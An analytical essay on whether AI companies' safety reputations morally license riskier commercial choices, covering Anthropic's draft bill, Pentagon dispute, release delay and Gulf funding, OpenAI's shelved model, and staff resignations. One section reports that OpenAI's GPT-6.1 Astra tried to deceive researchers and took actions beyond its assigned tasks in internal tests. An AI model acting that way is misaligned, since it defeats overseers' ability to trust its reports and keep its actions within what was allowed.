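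Anthropic's reputation for safety came before the draft and concerned the same area. It was debatable whether the draft was a bad act, at least to the people who wrote it. Effron and Monin found that a good record helps most in such ambiguous cases. But Anthropic's public defense of the draft relied more on legal precedents and political constraints than on its own record. There is also no comparable draft from a company without a safety reputation. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments must set the rules and private companies should not act alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it is much easier to support that general principle than a particular clause.

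The critics held Anthropic to a higher standard because of its reputation, and it made some concessions within days. This resembles the finding in the study of chief executives' pay that bad press was followed by pay cuts when an executive looked hypocritical. Because of its safety credential, Anthropic seems to have received less leniency than observer-licensing would predict.

### OpenAI shelves a model

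On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

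In this case too, OpenAI already had its safety credential when it judged the model against its own safety standard. The result was the opposite of what moral licensing predicts. Managers who felt that past care had earned them some leeway could have called the test results borderline and launched anyway.

With this decision, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help. But Gangwar notes that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. It still had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also have little use for an agent that deceives them or opens their apps without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might have held the model back too.

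We don't know how many companies without a safety credential have quietly dropped a model with similar faults. They have less reason to announce it, because OpenAI could present the cancellation as evidence of its caution, while a company with no such reputation would mostly draw attention to its failure. Public cases of restraint will therefore come disproportionately from companies with safety credentials, even if other companies show just as much restraint.

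One cautious decision also can't rule out a small licensing effect, which would change the votes of only a few managers in a hundred. A severe test failure would push most managers towards refusing, whatever their record, so any licensing would be easier to find in decisions about models that narrowly passed or failed.

### Anthropic refuses the Defense Department

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, with similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump responded with an order against its products. The department also labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

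Anthropic stood by these limits in the same week it published a looser version of its safety framework. Its staff, competitors and record of caution were the same in both cases. A general feeling of moral entitlement should have made both concessions easier, but the company only loosened the framework.

The difference may be how obvious each concession would have looked. Outsiders can't easily judge the loosening of a technical framework, and Anthropic had arguments ready for it. Dropping a limit on mass surveillance at the government's demand would have looked like a plain reversal. In Effron and Monin's experiment, a good record gave no protection when the bad act was blatant and in the same area as the good ones. The reputation account of licensing can therefore explain why a company would loosen its framework but keep its limits on military use. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require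 licensing, could be that companies avoid embarrassing themselves.

Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Anthropic's military limits as part of a long effort to build a story about safety that strengthens its market position. They also point out that Anthropic was among the first leading AI companies to work closely with US national security agencies. A refusal can help a company's brand, but marketing explains this one only if Anthropic expected to gain more from customers who admired it than it would lose from the government and its contractors. That was a large gamble, and the company could have avoided it by accepting the terms before the dispute became public.

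OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of the same week. It accepted use for lawful purposes and said that the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and protected human responsibility for the use of force. Both companies had safety credentials but chose differently, so the credentials did not determine the choice. Their choices may have depended more on how far each company trusted the government to interpret the law.

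### A delay that investors liked

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay to the model's training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described limits on its public release and on its use by employees, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause in general release. The difference matters because a company can use a model it hasn't released to build the next one.

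Amodei said the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. These are measurable sacrifices, and outsiders can check in January whether the safeguards improved or the company launched anyway.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, adding over $70 billion to the value of a company already worth more than a trillion dollars. By comparison, six weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue, at the third-quarter rate, is about $8 billion. Rumors that weekend about a breakthrough in encryption may also have moved the price. Still, a delay that makes stockholders richer is weak evidence of sacrifice, and in one set of experiments only costly good acts led to more good behavior.

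The announcement came after months of criticism, including over the draft bill, so it may have been an attempt to repair the company's reputation. Amodei's proposals for new laws were also stricter than the draft, and included outside evaluators working inside AI companies and limits on using AI models to build more capable successors. But he had already called for slower development in an essay published before the draft leaked, so the whole idea can't have come from the backlash. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also cites the company's record of giving up revenue for its mission, this time in support of a cautious step.

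Competition still limited how far Anthropic would go alone. Amodei suggested that the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The shorter wait is consistent with competitive pressure, since a company loses less ground to rivals when they all have to wait than when it waits alone.

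Some observers doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. In June, when it proposed a way for the world to slow or pause AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That view will look stronger if the November delay ends with a launch on time and no published improvement in safeguards.

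### Why a high safety rating doesn't rule out licensing

Independent ratings tend to place Anthropic at or near the top. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked outside experts to grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range.

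A company can do better than its rivals and still be morally licensed, because licensing means doing worse than the company itself would have done without the credential. Suppose a careful lab runs eight safety tests before each release, but would have run nine if its managers had no record of caution to look back on. Licensing has led the lab to skip one test, even if it still runs three more than a careless rival.

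An improving safety grade wouldn't rule out moral licensing. A lab might have run seven tests last year and eight this year because of a new law, but would have run a ninth if it hadn't already had a good record. A poor grade wouldn't be evidence of licensing either, since a lab may skip half of its tests simply because nobody there cares about them.

Nolan reported that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic had outranked its competitors with a C+, but the best company in an industry may still fall short of what safety requires.

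Safety ratings can add to the problem they are meant to reveal by giving companies another credential. Graders rely heavily on published frameworks and disclosures, so a company can raise its grade partly by publishing more. A record of which promises each company kept would be more useful. Anthropic's 2026 framework provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

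## How AI company leaders, staff and supporters explain commercial choices

Moral licensing is a claim about what people feel comfortable doing. The reasons leaders and employees give for their choices are a better guide to this than ratings and policy documents, which don't record feelings. However, people choose their words for an audience and may not know their own motives.

### Three ways to defend a choice

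People at AI companies mostly defend commercial choices by pointing to the company's record, the good the choice will do, or rivals who would behave worse. A manager at the invented lab could use any of these arguments to justify cutting the tests from eight weeks to five.

| Argument | What the manager might say | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "We have shown we are careful, so this is acceptable." | What the lab did in the past |
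| Consequences | "Launching first will pay for safety research and give us a say in the rules." | What the lab does with the money and influence |
| Comparison | "Our rival tests for only two weeks." | Whether the lab's launch holds the rival back |

Only the argument from the record is direct evidence of licensing, because the other two don't depend on past good conduct. Even this argument can be legitimate. If the manager says that tests of the last six models found every serious fault within five weeks, she is using the past as evidence of how well the tests work. But if she says only that the lab cares about safety, she is relying on the lab's character when the question is about its software.

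The comparison with rivals is a sound argument if the lab's launch would replace the rival's. Suppose the rival's model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and the lab's model has a 1% chance. If customers will take only one of them, the lab's launch halves the risk. If both companies launch, the chance of at least one accident rises to about 3%, so the more careful company has increased the risk. A manager who keeps mentioning the rival after learning that it will launch anyway is no longer predicting that the lab's launch will reduce risk, and is only making the lab look good, much as a moral credential would.

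Few people would tell colleagues that their own good conduct entitled them to behave badly, so a lack of such statements is weak evidence that nobody feels that way. The statements that reach the public come mostly from leaks, public disputes and resignations, so they show which arguments people at these companies use, but not how common each one is.

### A staff memo about Gulf investment

On July 20, 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a leaked Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* notes that he accepted that this would "enrich dictators", although he had earlier argued that democracies needed to set the terms for powerful AI. Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar.

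His main argument was about consequences. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, quotes his estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and his view that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the makers of the most capable models. The money would benefit both the mission and the business, so we can't tell from this argument which of them motivated him.

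Amodei also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. He was complaining that the rule was impractical, which doesn't fit any of the three arguments. In the lines reporters quoted, he didn't claim that Anthropic's past conduct had earned it an exception, although its refusal of Saudi money would have been an obvious example.

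He sounded uncomfortable with the deal. He called the benefit to dictators "a real downside" and wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." His regret is evidence against a moral credential, which would have made the deal look less bad to him, but not against moral credits. Expressing regret can also serve as a small credential with employees, who may conclude that a chief executive who struggles with a decision wouldn't go too far.

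By June 2026, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX had backed Anthropic's $65 billion funding round and also owned stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). xAI had little reputation for safety and also took MGX's money, so the need for capital is enough to explain why an AI company would accept it. However, xAI may never have had the scruples that Anthropic had to overcome.

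### Amodei's list of costly decisions

Amodei came closer to defending Anthropic by pointing to its record in October 2026, after the company's draft AI bill leaked. Nathan Calvin of Encode had listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the rewritten safety framework and the draft bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's public reply that the company's costly steps for safety over the past year "far outweigh the list you've made".

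Those steps included backing a California AI safety law, applying strict filters against biological weapons, and recently contributing 5% of stock to a public benefit fund. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had also turned away firms under Chinese control and held back its Mythos model for four months. During those months it gave the model only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks.

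Setting good acts against bad ones this way resembles moral credits. Amodei accepted that some of the acts on Calvin's list were mistakes, as someone relying on credits would. But Calvin had asked about the company's character, and a company's overall conduct is a reasonable answer to that. Amodei also wrote his own list after the decisions, to answer a critic, so it can't show what he was thinking when he made them.

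Amodei relied much less on the record when he defended the individual items. As Mowshowitz reads him, he treated the computing deals and three other items as ordinary business, and defended the changes to the framework by saying the company needed flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remaining items better, including the bill. If he had thought that good deeds excused particular bad ones, he could have used them to excuse Anthropic's handling of the bill. Weighing good deeds against bad ones couldn't have settled the dispute over the bill anyway, because giving stock to charity has no bearing on when a government should be able to block a dangerous model.

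Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise the standard for everyone else by building AI responsibly, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". If the strategy works, rivals should adopt Anthropic's safeguards after the company shows that they are workable. Amodei wrote that he had learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company is "at the frontier". Calvin's list included an Anthropic comment that made the same point, "you can't do safety from second place". But Anthropic's leaders could use this argument to justify almost any step that keeps the company ahead, unless they say in advance how much risk would be too much.

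At other times Amodei has compared Anthropic with its rivals. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads an essay by Amodei as committing Anthropic to the race because others will go ahead regardless. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei apologized in March 2026 for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible". A low opinion of rivals makes it easier to believe that they would do worse, though the insult by itself doesn't justify any of Anthropic's choices.

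*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), describes a television interview from that September. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that the researcher's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. The researcher disagreed almost immediately. If Soares describes the exchange fairly, Amodei answered a question about AI's dangers by suggesting that other companies were the bigger worry. This is close to using a credential, because it gives no reason to think Anthropic's own models are safe. But Soares is a critic and chose the clip to support his argument.

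### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he took a job at a company he considers dangerous. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

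His case for joining is mostly about consequences. He hoped to help design Claude's character, and he expected Anthropic to be unusually willing to share evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. The AI industry seemed to him worse without Anthropic. He wasn't sure the company did more good than harm, but he thought his own job could be worthwhile even if it didn't. He reasoned that working for a harmful company is usually harmful because an extra employee normally strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but that particular jobs can still push in a better direction.

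Carlsmith's defense of the company's larger project relied on a comparison with rivals. He didn't think medical or economic benefits could justify the current risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the only viable justifications depend on the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways instead". He warned that people can misuse this argument, for example when they just want to be part of the action.

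A well-known objection to this argument is that if every company goes ahead because the others will, they may all end up in a race that none of them wanted, so perhaps each should behave as it wants the rest to behave. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, and that Anthropic's restraint wouldn't influence them. The strength of his reply depends on how many competitors really can't be persuaded, and people inside a company have an interest in overestimating that number.

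One of his remarks resembles a borrowed credential. He felt "more comfortable" joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because he preferred its attitudes toward safety. But those attitudes are also evidence about what the company will do, and he still thought Anthropic had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment. He also worried that people would take his joining as a stronger endorsement than he intended. A company can gain a credential by hiring people whom others trust, even if those people have published their doubts.

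A commenter accused Carlsmith of "tying himself in knots" to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. Readers can't tell from the essay which commenter is right, because a sincere argument and a rationalization can use the same words. Carlsmith did say that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

### What departing staff said

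Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that people who think the company is more likely than its competitors to do good have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead. It then "becomes easier to justify compromising on safety principles", Zarkesh writes.

Zarkesh thinks that a belief about which company would do the most good helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, its leaders weren't sure that it should work on making AI more capable at all. Then they aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually they came to see pushing towards AI that can improve itself as desirable. Moral credentials could also produce a gradual drift like this, but Zarkesh doesn't attribute it to pride in what Anthropic had already done.

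His letter also suggests how comparisons with rivals can become something close to licensing. If Anthropic's staff trusted OpenAI more, they would find it harder to justify their own speed on safety grounds, so they have an incentive to keep distrusting it. Zarkesh says the incentive is also personal, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. This matches the research by Effron and others in which people imagined worse alternatives when they needed to feel moral. Zarkesh adds that he didn't recognize the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, so interviews with current staff might miss such reasoning.

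Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation came up in the Cooper interview, had made a similar point in September 2026. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. Zarkesh wrote more than two months later and may have read Coxon's remarks, so the two accounts may not be independent.

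Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which makes it harder to dismiss his statement as self-serving. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and asked other employees to rethink their work. Some agreed with him publicly while staying in their jobs. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) saw this as a difference from earlier resignations. One of them, Anthropic's alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's reputation hadn't removed these employees' doubts, although a researcher can have doubts and still feel better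 about working there than anywhere else.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, described pressure to act against one's values when he resigned in February 2026. Global News quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and VKTR notes that he had seen this in himself as well as in the organization. Someone who feels this pressure is still aware of the conflict, which a moral credential would be expected to hide.

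The economic researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI after growing frustrated that the company had reportedly become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use, according to The American Bazaar. Another OpenAI researcher resigned over the decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, in the same week that Sharma resigned. Ordinary commercial interest is a good explanation for what both researchers objected to. But people who resign are unusual, and colleagues who are comfortable with a company's choices have little reason to publish a letter saying so.

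Anonymous surveys could reach employees who stay. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes an employee who said in an internal survey that coming to work felt like putting themselves out of a job. That remark is about automation, so it isn't evidence of how employees feel about risky releases. Researchers could learn more by surveying staff about why they accepted a particular decision and counting how many cited the company's record, the expected benefits or the behavior of rivals.

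Some employees try to guard against gradual changes in their own standards. One who joined Anthropic in 2021 has described listing in advance what would make them quit, including a severe or willful violation of the company's safety framework. The employee also resolved not to count pay as a reason to stay. A written list should help against moral credentials, because a person who later wants to explain away a doubtful act has to face what they wrote beforehand. But the company can rewrite its framework, and a critic has asked whether the 2026 revision should count as a violation.

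### How OpenAI writes about ethics and safety

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* looks for patterns in OpenAI's language rather than relying on a few memorable quotations. Its three researchers collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They sorted related words into 75 concepts and counted them year by year. They also used software to group phrases with similar meanings, and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

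Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer who had been chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber. OpenAI had labeled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in the research publications, appearing in 31 of 180 (17%), and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. Mentions of risk in the web articles rose from 45 in 2022 to 386 in 2024.

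The researchers conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and alignment, which gave technical staff more authority than social scientists or the people AI affects. They call this significant ethics-washing and argue that outsiders should impose rules on AI companies. OpenAI's vocabulary clearly changed, but word counts alone don't establish ethics-washing. A company can work on bias or child safety without writing the word "ethics", and the researchers didn't compare OpenAI with another company to see whether its language was unusual.

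Counts can also mislead when a word has several meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the web articles from 2017, mostly in its technical sense of a program's rule for choosing its next action. Similarly, a count of "safe" includes both OpenAI's explanations for delaying a model and its explanations for releasing one. To look for moral licensing, researchers would have to find passages that defend a decision and check whether they cite past care as a reason.

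*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* also draws on a 2025 book by Karen Hao for examples of how OpenAI's leaders spoke. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever redefined openness as openness in spirit, and co-founder Greg Brockman presented AI as a neutral force serving humanity. Hao argues that the company's unenforceable ethical statements hid its departures from earlier commitments to openness. Redefining a promise can make breaking it look harmless, as a moral credential might, but a company can do this without ever having kept the promise.

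### Do supporters give Anthropic more latitude?

Many people who worry about the dangers of AI supported Anthropic from its early days by investing in it, working there or recommending it. Critics say these supporters have excused conduct they would condemn at other companies. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on Calvin's exchange with Amodei, Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done the nine things on his list, Anthropic's employees would have treated them as proof of greed.

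Anthropic's early statements about the frontier give the critics a stronger case. Carlsmith mentions some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed to not pushing the frontier, and he finds it plausible that this impression helped the company's credibility. Anthropic later pushed the frontier. He thinks its reluctance was sincere, because it had given something up to hold back, and that overcoming sincere reluctance differs from breaking a promise. A critic could reply that supporters would not have looked for this distinction if Meta had done the same.

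Close ties can also discourage criticism. Carlsmith acknowledges a concern that people may be less willing to speak out against Anthropic because so many safety researchers now work there. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, urges Anthropic's employees to ask whether the company's leaders would keep their promises to staff if that meant falling behind in the race. People with friends or investments at the company may find that question unwelcome.

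Anthropic's defenders argue, with good reason, that if everyone who fears AI refused to build it, it would be built by those who care least about the danger. A leading company can also show that safeguards are practical and speak to lawmakers with authority. Zarkesh, despite leaving, credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, and making real sacrifices such as delaying its next model. Supporters who trust Anthropic more than its rivals for these reasons may only be responding to evidence.

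That defense is weaker if Anthropic's position doesn't give it influence over other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of Zarkesh's letter, includes his view that the race to the top hasn't worked because Anthropic alienated the companies it hoped would follow its example. He wants Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to spend more time talking to each other. Supporters who give Anthropic latitude for its influence should therefore want to know which safeguards its rivals adopted because of Anthropic.

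Supporters trust a company too much when they stop checking that trust against new evidence, or extend it to matters the company's record doesn't cover. Mowshowitz tries to avoid this by separating two judgments, writing that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". People may excuse too much if they only compare a company with the alternatives, or miss real differences between companies if they only ask whether it is doing enough.

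Some critics also appear to apply a harsher standard. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* responded to the Gulf memo by stressing that "even Anthropic", which had presented itself as more ethical than OpenAI, was giving in to temptation. So8res argues that people who take on building superintelligence also take on "an even greater responsibility" to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Being safer than the competition would not meet that standard. Both responses resemble the penalty for hypocrisy that researchers found in studies of executives.

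Critics may also focus on Anthropic because it is more likely to respond. Amodei answered Calvin in detail and thanked him for his scrutiny, and the company promised to revise its bill. An advocate with limited time has good reason to press a company that sometimes changes course, even if she thinks its rivals are worse.
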